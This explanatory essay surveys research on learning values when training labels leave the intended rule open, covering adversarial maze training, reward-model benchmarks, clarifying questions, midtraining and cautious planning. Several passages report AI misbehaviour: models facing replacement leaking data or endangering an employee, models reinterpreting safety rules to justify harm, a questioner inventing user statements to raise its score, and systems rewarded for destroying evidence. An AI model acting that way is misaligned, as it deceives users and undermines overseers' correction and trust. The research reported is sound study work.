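With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until separating levels made up about 10% of the total. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. Both shares are much higher than most developers would expect to reach by chance. The corner task also needed more than the 2% that had sufficed in CoinRun. With either adversary, 1% was enough in the corner task. When ACCEL knew the exact best possible return for each level, it was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

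In most real problems, nobody knows the best possible return, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever earned in that level. This worked less well, and in the key task ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Separating levels had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return in them by luck. The estimate therefore stayed too low and made the agent's regret look small, and the adversary filled its store with less useful levels.

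The researchers placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze and found that some trained agents did well in most positions but failed in a few. Adversarial training takes about 80 minutes a run instead of 40 for the corner and dish tasks.

The adversary's edits determine which distinctions it can find. In the main experiments, edits could not change whether a level separated the candidate rules, so the adversary could only multiply separating levels that had already appeared. In a further experiment, edits could move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL then prevented the failure even when the original levels contained no separating cases. A developer who can't list the important distinctions may still be able to write an editor that changes many things at random, which is easier. But the editor won't change anything the simulator doesn't represent.

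### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in separating levels, though they acknowledge that it may not be in practice. This is a small assumption for a maze, because a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. For a value learner, whether the reward is correct in those levels is the main question. Suppose the adversary builds a level where the agent can produce either a happy person or a mimicking figure that takes fewer resources to make, and a reward model that follows rule S scores the agent's choice. An agent that makes figures gets a high score, so its measured regret is zero. The adversary then moves on to other levels, even though the developer needed to see this one.

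The method therefore addresses goal misgeneralisation but not the errors of a learned reward. The same search could still help with those errors if the adversary instead looked for levels where the best policy under one candidate reward model does badly under another. It would not need the true reward to find these levels, and people could then judge them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this variant, but they suggest that future methods treat the true goal as undetermined in rare levels.

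### Searching before release and after it

These methods fit together into a procedure that a developer can follow before releasing a system:

1. Build a pool of unlabelled cases from several sources. Include realistic cases from the intended use, labelled cases with one feature changed, and the outcomes that score highest under the learned values, since optimisation will steer towards those.
2. Train at least two rules that fit the labels and differ on the pool. Repeat this with other starting points and more heads, because two heads can leave out an overlapping rule such as S × M.
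3. Rank the pool by disagreement and read the cases at the top. Set aside any where the rules differ only because one of them has learned to recognise the source of the pool.
4. Put the remaining cases to people. If the answers leave every rule wrong about a large share of them, the right rule is probably missing, and the search has to start again with more rules.
5. Repeat the search with a pool from a new source. Stop only when several new sources in a row have produced no disagreement that matters for the intended use.

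A search before release can't cover cases that don't exist yet, but the developer can keep the rejected rules and run them alongside the chosen one after release. With DivDis this adds little computation, because the heads share most of the network. A case on which the rules differ sharply is a candidate for human review, even if the chosen rule classifies it with high confidence. A rise in such cases is a sign that the system is meeting unfamiliar kinds of cases.

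The records need careful reading because the system's own actions influence them. A system that already avoids a certain kind of situation will seldom record it, and people may change their behaviour in response to the system, as the army did with its disguised tanks. A small random sample of cases is therefore worth reviewing alongside those the rules flag, since only the random sample can reveal an error shared by every rule.

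### A benchmark that changes what counts as right

A test can also be designed to include cases on which the rules disagree. Most benchmarks for reward models pair a good answer with a bad one, so a model can pass by learning a single standard of quality. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wanted to distinguish that standard from a rule that accounts for what the particular user asked for.

For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed clearly in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four versions of the request, each making a different answer the right one. One task is to define armed robbery. A short, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each request also has two paraphrases, to test whether a model's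 ranking of the answers depends on the wording.

A model that ignores the request would rank the four answers in the same order every time, so its top-ranked answer would be right for one request in four. Over the four requests, it would correctly decide 6 of the 12 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. It would also be perfectly consistent. The table compares this hypothetical model with three of the 24 that Zhou and Li tested.

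| Model | Correct in pairs | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the request (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, used as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

No model picked the right answer more than half the time. The three real models in the table did better than a model that applies a single standard of quality, but Qwen2.5-7B did worse when it scored each answer separately, with 43.8% correct in pairs and 20.0% for the best of four. The Qwen3 model was about as accurate as the Skywork model, a model trained specifically to predict rewards, despite having about thirty times as many parameters. Qwen3's rankings changed far more often than Skywork's when only the wording of the request changed.

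The benchmark covers a narrow range of distinctions. Zhou and Li held correctness constant and varied only style, in English text written by language models. They checked a random fifth of the tasks by hand. They didn't investigate whether a reward model that does well on the benchmark leads to better behaviour when a developer trains a system on its scores. A good result would show that a reward model responds to the style a user wants, but it wouldn't show whether the model values minds or smiles.

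### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system passes every one of n tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests with no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. After 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%.

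The limit applies only to cases from the same source as the tests. A reward model with rule S can fail on every mimicking figure and still be well within the 0.3% limit if it fails on only one case in 1,000 overall. To show that a reward model fails on fewer than 1% of figures, a developer needs about 300 tests on figures without a failure. If figures make up one random case in 1,000, that takes about 300,000 random cases, and if the source contains no figures, random sampling will never produce one. Building 300 figures on purpose takes far less work, but a developer can do it only after thinking of figures or finding one through a search.

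The tests also have to be independent. RMGAP contains 13,164 requests, but they come from 1,097 tasks, and a model that misunderstands one task may fail on all twelve of its requests. The number of tasks is therefore the safer value for n. Similarly, if a developer finds one separating case and writes 300 variations of it, the results may show only that the system handles that one case.

Finally, whether a test counts as clean depends on who judges it. If the figures are so lifelike that the judges mistake them for people, a model that rates the figures good will pass every test, and the calculated limit will fall towards zero as the number of tests grows.

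## Getting the missing information from people

Once a developer suspects that the labels leave out a distinction, people have to supply it. The system can ask them questions, the developer can add labelled cases in which the distinction matters, or someone can write a rule. Adding cases or writing a rule requires a person to think of the distinction first, perhaps with the help of an algorithm that searches for separating cases. The system can come up with a question on its own, so asking could in principle reveal a distinction the developer never considered.

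### Brains before breezes

Soares worried about the order in which a system would ask its questions. The labels alone give his hypothetical learner no reason to ask about brains before wind and elevation. If every happy person in the training data has a brain and is standing in a light breeze, the labels carry equally little information about whether each one matters.

Decision theory offers a way to rank the questions, which is to ask how much each answer would improve what the system does next. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

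value = (expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected utility of the best action now).

Suppose a system can produce either a happy person, worth 1, or a mimicking figure. The figure saves resources worth 0.2, and it is worth a further 1 if rule S is right but nothing more if rule M is right. The system gives each rule a probability of 0.5. Without asking, its best choice is the person, because the figure's expected value is only 0.7. If it first asks which rule is right, it will make the figure (1.2) when the answer is S and the person (1) when the answer is M, for an average of 1.1, so the question is worth 0.1. Asking whether people care about the breeze is worth nothing if neither choice affects the breeze, even if the system is just as unsure of the answer.

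This only helps if the system starts with sensible probabilities. Large buildings change the wind around them, so a system that gives breezes an even chance of mattering as much as happiness would have reason to ask about wind before it builds anything, and the same goes for countless other features. A system that is already 99% sure of rule S would put the value of the question about minds at only 0.008, so it would rank that question last when it most needs the answer.

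The missing information may come from the good model of people that Soares suggested, which would already indicate what they are likely to care about. The objection on Arbital's page was that a capable reasoner could predict people's answers anyway. The reply was that it can't rely on such predictions while it is still learning what a "user" is. Another commenter wanted systems to respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when to stop and ask.

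The reply is weaker for language models, because they learn what users are and roughly what users want in pretraining, before anyone shows them a labelled outcome. These early, easy inferences can then guide the later ones. Researchers can measure how well they guide the choice of questions.

### Teaching a language model to ask

*Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that language models rarely ask clarifying questions. One way to teach them is to hide part of a complete account of what someone wants and reward the model for recovering the hidden part. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) does this with user profiles. It removes answers from a profile step by step and trains a model to ask the questions that would restore them.

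M R and colleagues used detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as a short request for a picture. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could then question a simulated user. This user was a second language model that had the full description but answered only what it was asked. The assistant's reward was the share of the hidden details that its final description included.

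The researchers tested the assistant on 78 new photographs and allowed it one question for each hidden detail. It recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. The trained assistant's questions were also at least 20 words longer on average, which may account for some of the gain. When it could decide when to stop asking, it asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details.

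M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed 456 sessions. Each person tried to reproduce a target picture by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, the resulting pictures matched the targets significantly better, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time.

The results show that a model can learn which questions are worth asking, but the method depends on the complete descriptions. If the people who described the photographs never mentioned some kind of detail, the assistant got no reward for asking about it. A value learner trained the same way on accounts of good outcomes would learn to ask about whatever the writers included. If every writer had considered mimicking figures too obvious to mention, it would not learn to ask about them.

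### How much the questions add

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing Soares's suggestion, because its method begins with a statistical model of people. A user asks for help with a problem and has preferences about the answer, such as wanting formal definitions or a conversational tone. Each task has 20 to 30 possible criteria, but a typical user cares about only two to four, so most questions chosen at random concern something the user doesn't care about.

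Their system, CAPE, first learns from many complete profiles how preferences go together. It then asks a new user five questions. After each answer, it updates its estimate of what kind of person the user is, which also updates its estimates of the user's preferences on every criterion it hasn't asked about. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE raises its estimate that the user wants formal definitions and asks about those next.

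In the table, an answer written with no knowledge of the user scores 0, and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model instructed to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
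| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

A system gets most of the benefit by assuming that a user is average, without asking any questions. CAPE's five questions add only four to six points. Choosing the questions carefully adds even less, since five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the remaining gap and five random ones closed 21%. So Soares's guess looks right for ordinary preferences, where a good model of people already contains most of the answer.

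The model trained by reinforcement learning shows that his worry was also realistic. On one medical task, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. None of the eight cared about any of these. In four out of five answers, users said they had no strong preference, but the model kept following its fixed list.

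All the users in these experiments were simulated, and real people are less consistent. CAPE also chooses from a list of criteria that it receives in advance, and Bose and colleagues leave discovering new ones to future work. CAPE's strength comes from using the way people's preferences usually go together, so it has no average to use for a distinction on which nobody has yet expressed a preference.

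### What one contrasting pair settles

A developer who has already thought of the mimicking figures doesn't need the system to ask about them. It is simpler to show people a happy person and a figure that looks the same, and record which they prefer. If they choose the person and there is no doubt about the answer, the comparison counts against Rule S, which scores the two equally.

The earlier calculation with two weights shows how much the new comparison leaves open. The original labels fixed the sum of the weights at 2 and left an 8% probability that w_M, the weight on minds, was negative. The new comparison rules that out, because the person outscores the figure exactly when w_M is positive. But w_S, the weight on signs of happiness, may also be positive, and then a figure still has some value. If a person costs as much to make as a thousand figures, the figures are the better purchase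 whenever w_S is above 0.002. The comparison lowers the learner's probability of that only from 92% to 91%.

The learner's data now shows that a person is better than a figure, but the learner would still spend its whole budget on figures. Comparing a room full of figures with an empty room would help far more. If people value the two rooms equally, then w_S is zero and w_M must be 2. Someone who builds contrasting pairs should therefore vary the quantities and include pairs where one side is empty, because an optimising system will trade one thing against another.

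A pair also doesn't show which of its differences mattered. A person and a figure might differ in having a mind, a living body, human parents, warm skin and the ability to hold a conversation. Suppose an outcome is good only if it has every feature on some list. The single comparison fits all 31 lists that can be made from these five features. Five more comparisons, each removing only one feature, would identify the right list. Some of these are easy to describe, such as a person with cold skin. But nobody knows how to remove a mind without changing the body or the conversation, so people would have to judge that case from a description.

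Like a "bad" label on the figure, the comparison can't separate rule M from rule S × M either.

Pairs that differ in one feature also have a drawback. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar treated it as a warning sign when a dataset's makers produce one answer by editing the other, because a single set of scores may then fail to reproduce people's choices. A developer can reduce that risk by mixing edited pairs with pairs whose items were produced separately.

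### A hundred and sixty-four examples

A few cases in which two possible rules lead to different choices can have a large effect on a language model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) had models act as dispatchers who choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. A model could choose the most profitable option or follow a fictional charter with seven clauses. In 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both rules led to the same choice, so the examples could not show which rule was meant.

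Before the fine-tuning, Baines and colleagues trained the models on a large collection of documents, a step known as midtraining. One model's documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and another's described dispatchers who maximise profit. On new cases where the two rules disagree, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second followed the profit rule 92% of the time.

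The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the rules disagree and the dispatcher goes against the documents. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had trained on 190 million tokens (words and pieces of words) about following it. The second model's preference for profit fell from 92% to 46%.

Anyone who has found a missing distinction may therefore need only a small number of labelled cases to supply it. The maze experiments described earlier often needed more than 2%, so that figure isn't a general rule. But 164 wrong labels would have just as large an effect in the wrong direction. If labellers mistake a few convincing figures for people, those labels may outweigh everything else the developer provides.

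The model that followed the charter and the one that had mostly abandoned it knew its clauses about equally well and endorsed it at similar rates. The difference appeared when the models had to choose a ship, so a developer who had only asked them about their values would have missed it.

### Telling the system what the examples mean

The charter documents give a system a written rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show the appeal of this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same statements of preference, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explain these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explain them by a fondness for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American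 positions on economic and cultural questions.

The labels fit both values equally well, and the written explanation determined which one the model learned. In principle, a developer could use the same method for S and M by writing that the happy people in the examples are good because they have happy minds.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. Models managing a company's email discovered that they might be replaced, and sometimes responded by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. After training on both the written principles and examples of good conversation, the rate of such behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the principles nor the examples alone came close to these reductions. With the principles, the first model also needed only about a fortieth as many labelled examples to reach a similar result.

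One version of the principles listed five rules without reasons, and some models trained on it reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed sub-rules reduced the figure to 12%, and adding explanations of the same length reduced it to 2%. Reasons seem to help a model apply rules as their writers intended, though this evidence comes from one set of rules and one kind of test.

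Baines and colleagues found limits to what models learn from documents. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. The models followed the five clauses almost perfectly. One model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. For a second model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed stories of dispatchers obeying those two clauses and left only descriptions of the clauses.

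The type of later training also matters. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the models mostly came to prefer profit, and some quoted the charter in their written reasoning before choosing profit anyway. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similarly disappointing result. Training a model on documents about well-behaved AI led to much the same scores on the paper's chat and agent tests as training it on documents about badly behaved AI.

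A written rule can help a system choose between two readings of the examples, but it is much less reliable for a distinction that no example illustrates, as with the figures. A developer who writes the rule about minds should therefore add labelled examples of figures too.

### Stress-testing a written specification

Large developers now write long documents, called specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, but these have gaps too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict or leave a point open, the outcome depends on the people who rank answers and the algorithms that learn from those rankings. Two labellers using the same document may then label by different rules.

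Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such gaps on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that no answer could satisfy without favouring one value over the other. It then wrote two more versions in which the user leans towards one of the values. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs.

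Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on two values, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. They set the threshold for a serious split at 1.5, which is the result when half the answers score 3 and half score 6. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed widely on more than 70,000.

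Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models indicates a fault in the specification by checking the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three models served as judges, one of which was also among the five. The judges found that all five answers broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. When five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules probably allow no good answer.

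Close reading of some cases reveals several kinds of gap in the specification. Some principles contradict each other. Models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm, but these principles conflict when a user requests risky information that has a legitimate research use. Other principles are open to interpretation. For example, the instruction to take an objective point of view gives little guidance on whether a company should charge poorer regions less. The text is also sometimes too coarse. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon at home, every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The specification treats all these answers as equally acceptable.

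Disagreement between the models doesn't prove that there is a gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in their pretraining and other training, and that Claude models produced the list of values and did most of the scoring. Agreement is even weaker evidence that there is no gap. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good, yet the researchers argue that the models should have written it under the specification's principles on presenting all sides. The test would also miss any distinction that all the models overlook.

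### Where the ambiguity goes

The judges in that study had the full specification in front of them, but any two of them gave the same verdict in only 68% to 77% of cases. One dispute concerned a parent who wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Two judges applied the same requirement of factual accuracy to the resulting curriculum. One accepted it because everything in it was true, while the other rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate.

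He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that lawyers should expect this, since applying any text to new circumstances takes interpretation. They gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift and told it to obey Asimov's laws of robotics. When it learned that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple inside to protect them. It later released them on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good. Hibbard had objected in 2001 that applying such laws takes judgement, which the model supplied in this case.

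He and colleagues measured how often this happens with the kind of rules developers use. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and had five open language models judge whether answers in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

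The researchers borrowed two remedies from the law. The first is to rewrite a rule until different readers reach the same verdict, as an agency does when it turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The second is to keep the rule and tell every reader how to interpret it, for instance narrowly, by its exact words, or broadly, by its purpose. They tried twelve such instructions on the five most disputed rules. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the models had no instruction, but how much the instructions helped depended on the rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few worked.

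Written rules remove some ambiguity. The rule "Give no credit to things that only look happy" excludes S, which no number of the original labels could do. The remaining ambiguity is in what "happy" means and what a reader takes as evidence of it. A judge who can see only outward signs will apply the new rule by looking at faces, and will accept the figures. Agreement among judges doesn't fix this, because five judges who all read "happy" as "smiling" will agree perfectly.

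The three methods therefore work best together. A developer can write the rule with its reason, build contrasting pairs that the rule should settle, and have several judges independently apply the rule to the pairs. Where the judges disagree, the developer asks people what they meant, then adds both the answer and the labelled pair to the training data.

### When people cannot see the difference

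In the cases so far, people could judge correctly once they saw the case. But if a figure is so lifelike that nobody can tell it from a person, questions, labels and rules all have the same problem, because people can only respond based on what they believe the figure is.

The system may have information that people lack. If it built the figure, its internal model of the world may well include the fact that the figure has no mind. People could train the system to report such facts by using questions they can already answer, but two rules would fit that training. The system could learn to report what is true or to report what people would believe if they examined the evidence. The Alignment Research Center calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, meaning how to get a system to report the information it has when people can't check its answers.

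The two rules are related in the same way as M and S, but the usual remedy doesn't work. To separate them, a developer needs a case in which people would believe something false, together with a label that gives the truth. If the labellers know the truth, they aren't deceived. The developer could deceive one group and take the labels from a better-informed group, but the system might then learn to report what the better-informed group would believe, which would still be false wherever both groups are wrong.

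Mistaken labels make matters worse. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and are fooled on ten of them. A system that reports the truth matches 990 of the labels, while one that reports what people believe matches all 1,000. Training would favour the second system, and more labels of the same quality would increase its advantage.

### Learning from people who see only part of the case

A little algebra shows what such feedback can and can't reveal. Suppose people rate a smiling thing by its expected value, given what they believe. If they think it is a person with probability q, and persons and figures are worth a and b, the rating is

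qa + (1 − q)b.

If people have never heard of figures, q is 1 and the rating is a, whatever the thing really is. The value of b doesn't affect any rating, so no amount of feedback will reveal it. A system that maximises the ratings will make whichever of the two takes fewer resources to make.

Now suppose people know that figures exist but can't pick them out. They believe that 1% of the smiling things in a hospital are figures, and that half of those at a certain exhibition are. They rate smiling things at 0.99 in the hospital and 0.5 at the exhibition. If a is the value of a smiling thing that isn't a figure and b is the value of one that is, these ratings give the equations 0.99a + 0.01b = 0.99 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so the learner can work out that figures are worthless even though nobody has ever recognised one.

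This works only if the learner has information about what the raters believe. If it assumes they see everything, it will treat the lower ratings at the exhibition as a judgement on exhibitions. The raters' beliefs must also differ between the two places, because otherwise the two equations are identical and b stays unknown. So developers can recover some hidden distinctions by recording what each rater could see and had heard, which costs little compared with collecting more ratings.

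When people see only part of the situation, their ratings also reward a system for managing appearances. At the exhibition, a system scores 0.5 for a real happy person. If it can prove that the person is real, the score rises to 1, or 0.8 after subtracting 0.2 for the resources used. It will therefore use resources on proof that people wouldn't want if they could see for themselves. A system that makes figures gains by destroying the evidence that would distinguish them from real people.

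### Questions that change the answer

A system that talks to people can also affect what they believe and want. Soares noted that this would not be simple to forbid, because any question the system asks will influence the operator. If the system is rated on how well it satisfies its operator, it may be easier for the system to steer the operator towards preferences that take little effort to satisfy.

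Bose and colleagues saw a small version of this in simulation. When they gave the model trained by reinforcement learning a cooperative user who elaborated on every answer, the model began to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. The model's reward depended on the final score, and the inventions raised that score without helping the model learn what the user wanted. The user was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would accept such inventions. Even so, a developer who trains a system to ask questions should check the transcripts as well as the scores.

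Soares expected the difficulty to grow with the system's ability. Among people, an argument that persuades clever sceptics is often valid. But a powerful search for persuasive arguments may find some that are extremely persuasive and wrong. Asking a person to label such an argument as valid or invalid doesn't help, because reading it may be enough to convince them that it's valid.

His example applies to the lifelike figures. To decide whether such a figure has a mind, people may want a theory of consciousness, and they might ask a very capable system to write a paper explaining one. If the system aims to make readers feel that they finally understand, the paper may do that and still be wrong. Readers would then base every later label on the paper. A developer can limit the damage by collecting some judgements before anyone reads the system's arguments and comparing them with later ones.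 A large shift would not prove that the arguments were bad, but it would show which labels depend on them.

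## Choosing actions while several rules still fit

Even after asking questions and getting new labels, a system may have to act while more than one candidate rule still fits the data. It then needs a method for choosing an action, and that method can matter more than how probable each rule is.

### Two plans and two rules

Suppose a system can create either 100 happy people or 100,000 figures that mimic them. Rule S counts signs of happiness, so it scores the people at 100 and the figures at 100,000. Rule M counts happy minds, so it scores the people at 100 and the figures at 0. Let c be the probability the system assigns to rule S.

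The most common method is to maximise expected value. The people are worth 100 whichever rule is right, and the figures have an expected value of 100,000c, so the system builds figures whenever c is above 0.1%, even if it is 99.8% sure of rule M.

Such a system also gains little from finding out which rule is right. If it gives both rules equal credence, building figures straight away has an expected score of 50,000 points. If it first learns which rule is right, it scores 100,000 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50,050. Finding out adds only 50 points to the expected score, but if rule M is right, it results in 100 happy people instead of none.

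Researchers have hoped that a system unsure of its goal would be careful around the people who know the right goal. Taylor and colleagues warn that this caution disappears if the system becomes confident of something false. In the two-plan case, the caution is already weak when the system's credence is evenly split.

Two other methods give a different result. One ranks plans by their lowest score under any remaining rule, so it picks the people, whose lowest score is 100, over the figures, whose lowest is 0. The other rescales each rule so that its highest-scoring plan scores 1, and then takes the expected value. The figures then score 1 under rule S and 0 under rule M, while the people score 0.001 and 1, so the figures win only if c is above 50.025%.

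| Method, at equal credence | 100 people | 100,000 figures | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 50,000 | figures |
| Worst case | 100 | 0 | people |
| Expected value after rescaling | 0.5005 | 0.5 | people, by a hair |

Rescaling also makes the question worth asking. Learning the answer raises the expected score from about 0.5 to 1.

### What each method assumes

Maximising expected value assumes that a point under one rule is worth the same as a point under another. The labels partly support this, since both rules score a visibly happy person at 1. But a rule then influences the choice in proportion to how much its scores differ between the available actions, so an improbable rule that gives points for something easy to produce can outweigh a probable one.

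Rescaling assumes that every rule has the same amount at stake in the available plans, so the result depends on which plans are available. Suppose c is 0.6, so the system prefers the figures. Now add a third plan that makes a million figures and secretly harms many people, scoring 1,000,000 under rule S and −1,000 under rule M. Its expected score after rescaling is −3.4, so the system won't choose it. But adding it reduces the original figures' rescaled score under rule S from 1 to 0.1, and the system now prefers the people.

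Judging plans by their worst case needs no probabilities, so even a far-fetched rule can get a plan rejected. If the list includes a rule that counts every new person as a harm, the people's worst score falls to −100 and they rank below the figures.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the worst case also depends on where each rule puts its zero. Adding a constant to all of a rule's scores doesn't change which plan it prefers, but it can change which plan has the better worst case. If we shift both rules so that the figures score 0, the people score −99,900 under rule S and 100 under rule M, so the figures now have the better worst case. The earlier result relied on giving 0 to a world in which the system builds nothing.

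Changing where zero is set on the scoring scale doesn't help if the right rule is missing from the list. Suppose the list contains rule S and a second rule that counts only smiling things with warm skin. If warm figures cost twice as much as cold ones, the system can make 50,000 of them. Both rules give them 50,000 points, so they outscore the people even in the worst case.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

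Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot to work out for itself which parts of its reward function it could trust. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the reward that a designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

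A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and there is none where she expects the robot to work. A true reward that penalises lava would lead to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so what she wrote is equally good evidence for both. Similarly, if a designer writes rule S for a world without figures, the robot should treat rule M as equally well supported.

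The robot still needs a cautious way to use this information. Suppose the reward for crossing lava is equally likely to be −10 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward treats lava as harmless ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled possible reward functions and had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case total. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it for the whole route, probably because no single sampled reward function then had to contain the worst value for every kind of terrain.

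"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally often crossed the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In a harder version, the robots had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square, and the designer had fitted a reward to samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot using inverse reward design still avoided the lava. Both robots did worse when the designer instead based the reward on a classifier that sorted each square into one of the three familiar types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the behaviour it reasoned about was planned on the classified terrain, and classification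 is not a weighted sum of the raw measurements. It therefore had to both find a weighted sum that matched this behaviour and work out how uncertain the weights were.

Another test resembles the problem of S and M. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but on the test map one sensor read some squares as the target and the other read them as grass. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. A value learner that planned this way would favour happy people whose faces show it, because both rules agree on them, and would neglect happy people whose faces don't.

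Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution makes their robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would walk around a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important.

The method also can't find a distinction that its possible rewards don't represent. The experiments used weighted sums of features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no such sum would match the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says the possible true rewards can come from a richer family than the rewards designers write, as long as the robot has a prior over that family. This helps when a designer can't express a distinction, but someone still has to include it in the family. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write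 a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines these rewards as separate evidence. This is easier for designers, and adding an environment with figures could introduce the missing distinction.

### Limiting the worst possible loss

Skalse and colleagues' test shows only whether the ambiguity is harmless. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm it could do. They take all the rewards that fit the data, define a loss for the intended use, and choose the option whose largest possible loss across those rewards is smallest. A developer can use that worst-case loss to judge whether the data is good enough for the purpose.

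The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences under the rewards that still fit the feedback, and reports the midpoint. In a small simulation, a driver called Alice values balls, squares and triangles along a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. By those values, the first of two policies is better by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL reported 0.2, with a guarantee that the error was at most 0.82. A method that picked any reward that fit the data could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

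The guarantee is correct but not very useful here. The range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't even show which policy Alice prefers. A developer would learn that it is too early to act, which is valuable, but would then have to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

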